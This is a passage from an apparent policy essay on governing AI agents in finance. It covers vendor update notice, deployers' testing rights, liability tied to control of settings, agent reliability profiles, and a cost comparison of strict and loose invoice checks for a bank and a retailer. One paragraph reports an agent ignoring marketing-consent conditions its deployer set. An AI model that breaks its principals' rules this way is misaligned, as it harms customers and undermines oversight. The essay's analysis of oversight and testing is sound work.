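Many updates make an agent stricter in some ways and looser in others. A new model might catch more bad payments but miss more bad deletions. The vendor would have to test each type of action separately and give notice if the agent got noticeably worse at any of them.

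### A right to test on the deployer's own cases

The 2011 guidance expected banks to test the models they bought, but it didn't bind vendors. That gap suggests that customers need a contractual right to test, which would override bans on benchmarking like Salesforce's. Aldridge and Krawciw's published proposal for replay access goes further, because it would let customers rerun old cases on the exact version that decided them.

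Voroshilov found a good reason for deployers to test on their own data. In one set of records, ignoring the condition about professional investors added many more names, and the agent ignored it but still respected marketing consent. In another set, ignoring that condition added only a few names, and the same agent with the same instructions ignored consent in all 15 runs. A vendor testing on its own data couldn't have told the firm which of its rules the agent was likely to break.

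The vendor would have to supply a test environment in which the agent's payments and emails are never sent. The vendor might reasonably worry that an attacker would use it to try thousands of disguised invoices until one got through. Checking customers' identities and limiting each customer to 1,000 cases a month would reduce that risk, while still allowing the roughly 860 cases that the bank in the earlier example needed to compare two versions. An attacker who buys the product can already experiment with it, so the added risk is probably small.

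### Liability that follows control of the setting

Under the standard contracts, deployers bear most losses, even from settings they can't change. If liability depended on control, the vendor would be liable for the settings it fixes and the deployer for those it chooses. This rule is an inference from Calabresi's argument that losses should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and from the Rembrandt case, in which S&P was liable for adopting a figure it hadn't checked. Courts already consider control when they assign fault, but a contract rule could establish who is liable before a loss occurs.

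The vendor could pay only for harm that a stricter setting would have prevented, and only if it had developed that setting but not offered it. According to Anthropic's March figures, the first stage of its check flagged about 61% of the harmful actions that the full check missed, but the second stage allowed them. Records of both stages, if the vendor keeps them, would show which losses fall into this group.

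This rule would change the vendor's choice in the earlier example of a strict and a loose check. With the loose check, the vendor would owe about $10,400 for preventable harm. That is far more than the $4,050 the strict check would cost it in extra friction, so it would have good reason to offer the strict check. Once customers could choose either check, they would bear the losses from their choice. To keep customers careful, the rule should exclude any loss that an ordinary backup would have prevented.

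A vendor could exploit this rule by offering a choice that nobody understands, such as a slider with five positions and no error rates, and then arguing that every customer had chosen its own risk. A setting should therefore count as the customer's choice only if the vendor has published that setting's error rates. Publication would have to be compulsory, or vendors might respond to the new liability by withdrawing their figures.

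Defaults are harder to deal with because the vendor picks them but the customer can change them. Splitting the loss seems fairer than making either side bear all of it. A small firm that kept the recommended default should probably bear a smaller share than a bank with staff to review the setting.

### Independent verification

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each agent a standard record of what it may do and how well it has been tested. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the proposal's sponsor, MLCommons, is a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The September text is a working draft, and the next step is to try the idea on real agents.

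A profile covers one agent as one institution has set it up, because the same product is far riskier with the power to make payments than with permission only to read records. It sets out four things:

- how independently the agent works, on a five-tier scale
- the job and setting it is for
- the actions it may and may not take
- the controls around it

The independence tier depends on evidence as well as settings. If people must approve each important action but the logs show they approve by reflex, the agent moves up a tier. One way to test for this is to put harmless mistakes into the approval queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as Anthropic did with hired testers.

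Hsu and colleagues define three levels of assurance:

| Level | Who does the work | What the institution can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Asserted | The institution compiles its documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent | This is what we believe we have deployed |
| 2: Validated | The institution tests the agent in its own systems | No critical control failed under the conditions we tested |
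| 3: Verified | A qualified independent assessor runs the same tests | The same, with tests by somebody else |

An agent's overall level is its lowest level on any of the four parts. It must also pass certain minimum tests, however good its average is, which suits agents whose rare mistakes matter most. Results at these levels apply only to the institution's own systems. To compare institutions, an assessor would run their agents in a shared environment with hidden test cases that change regularly.

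A profile also lapses after an important change. In the paper's example, a bank's agent investigates problem payments but may not move money or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent, and its governance committee sees the suspension the same day. The bank can do this only if the vendor announces the update, so profiles depend on a rule requiring such notice.

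Profiles leave the choice of risk tolerance to the institution and its regulators. A bank could have a Level 3 profile for an agent with poorly chosen limits, as long as the agent stayed within them. The profile would still help the bank's board see what the limits were.

Keeping profiles current could take a lot of work. The two examples in the paper's appendix last a month at most. Hsu and colleagues report that BNY, an American bank, has more than 125 AI uses on its internal platform, so renewing a profile for each every month would mean about 1,500 renewals a year. They propose to save work by verifying a shared platform once and letting the agents built on it inherit the result. They acknowledge that one false claim about the platform would then undermine all those profiles.

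Hsu and colleagues also plan to settle assessors' qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules later, which leaves open who chooses and pays the assessor, a question that caused much trouble with credit ratings. If vendors or deployers can shop around for an assessor, Level 3 may not be worth much more than Level 2. One remedy, inferred from the ratings record, is for companies to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the assessors.

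Model developers have little internal scrutiny. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety policies, seven got 0% for internal audit. Those policies concern catastrophic risks, and a company may do more than it publishes. But a deployer can't assume that anyone inside the developer has independently checked the figures the developer provides.

### One invoice agent, two buyers

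Suppose a vendor sells the same invoice-paying agent to a bank and to a ten-person retailer. One invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent or wrong, and anyone who reviews it will notice. On its strict setting, the vendor's check misses 5% of bad invoices and sends 4% of good ones to a person for review. On its loose setting, it misses 15% of bad invoices and sends 0.5% of good ones.

| | Bank | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
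| Invoices a year | 40,000 | 600 |
| Cost of reviewing one | $15 | $10 |
| Loss from paying a bad one | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly cost, strict setting | about $64,000 | about $300 |
| Yearly cost, loose setting | about $123,000 | about $210 |

The bank should choose the strict setting and the retailer the loose one. At these error rates, the strict setting is better when a bad payment costs more than about 350 times as much as a review. That threshold is about $5,250 for the bank and $3,500 for the retailer.

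The bank can check the vendor's rates with a few hundred invented invoices. The retailer has nobody to write them, and would wait more than a year, on average, to see one real bad invoice. But the owner can more easily say how large a payment the business can afford to lose. If that limit is $1,000 and larger invoices go to the owner, then on the smaller ones the loose setting's extra misses would cost at most about $60 a year on average, compared with about $210 for the strict setting's extra reviews. The loose setting would still be cheaper even if it really missed 30% of bad invoices.

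If 20 invoices a year exceed the limit, the owner spends about $200 worth of time on them. That is probably more than the fraud the limit prevents on average, but one $20,000 mistake could close the business. A weekly limit of $5,000 would also help if the agent started paying the same invoice repeatedly.

The next table applies the six rules to both buyers. The results are an inference from the evidence on what each party can do. They differ sharply from current contracts, under which both buyers would bear nearly all the losses.

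| Setting | Buyer | Who sets it | Who sees it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Bank | The vendor writes a core list; the bank adds to it | Both, and the bank's examiners | Each for its own entries |
| | Retailer | The vendor | Both, in plain language | The vendor |
| Payment limit | Bank | The bank | Both | The bank |
| | Retailer | The owner, starting from a low default | Both | The owner, unless the software ignores the limit |
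| Block threshold | Bank | The bank, within a range the vendor has tested | Both, with error rates | The bank for its choice; the vendor for wrong error rates |
| | Retailer | The vendor | Both, with error rates | The vendor, up to the payment limit |
| Updates | Bank | The vendor proposes; the bank picks a date within 90 days | Both, with test results | The vendor for changes it didn't announce; the bank for those it accepted |
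| | Retailer | The vendor | Both, through a short notice | The vendor |

At a minimum, the core list should bar the agent from changing a supplier's bank details based only on a request in an invoice, and neither buyer should be able to remove this rule. Fraudsters often make such requests, which can cost the buyer money and leave the real supplier unpaid. The bank might add a rule that the agent must never pay a new supplier without approval. The agent also needs a threshold and a payment limit, because a list of rules can't cover an ordinary-looking invoice for goods that never arrived.

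The retailer doesn't choose its threshold, so the vendor is responsible for it. On the loose setting, the agent would miss about 0.09 bad invoices a year. With a $1,000 payment limit, that costs the vendor at most $90 a year per retailer, which it could add to the price. A fault that affected many retailers at once would be much more expensive. If 10,000 retailers each lost their full $5,000 weekly limit, the vendor would owe $50 million. It would need insurance or a cap on its total liability, but a cap would leave some retailers unpaid after such a fault.

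The retailer also gains little from a right to delay updates, since it can't test them. It would benefit more if the vendor released each update a month early to customers that do test, such as the bank. The bank might object to doing unpaid work for other customers, although it would want to run those tests anyway to protect itself. The bank's results would protect the retailer only partly, because fraudsters send banks and small shops different invoices.
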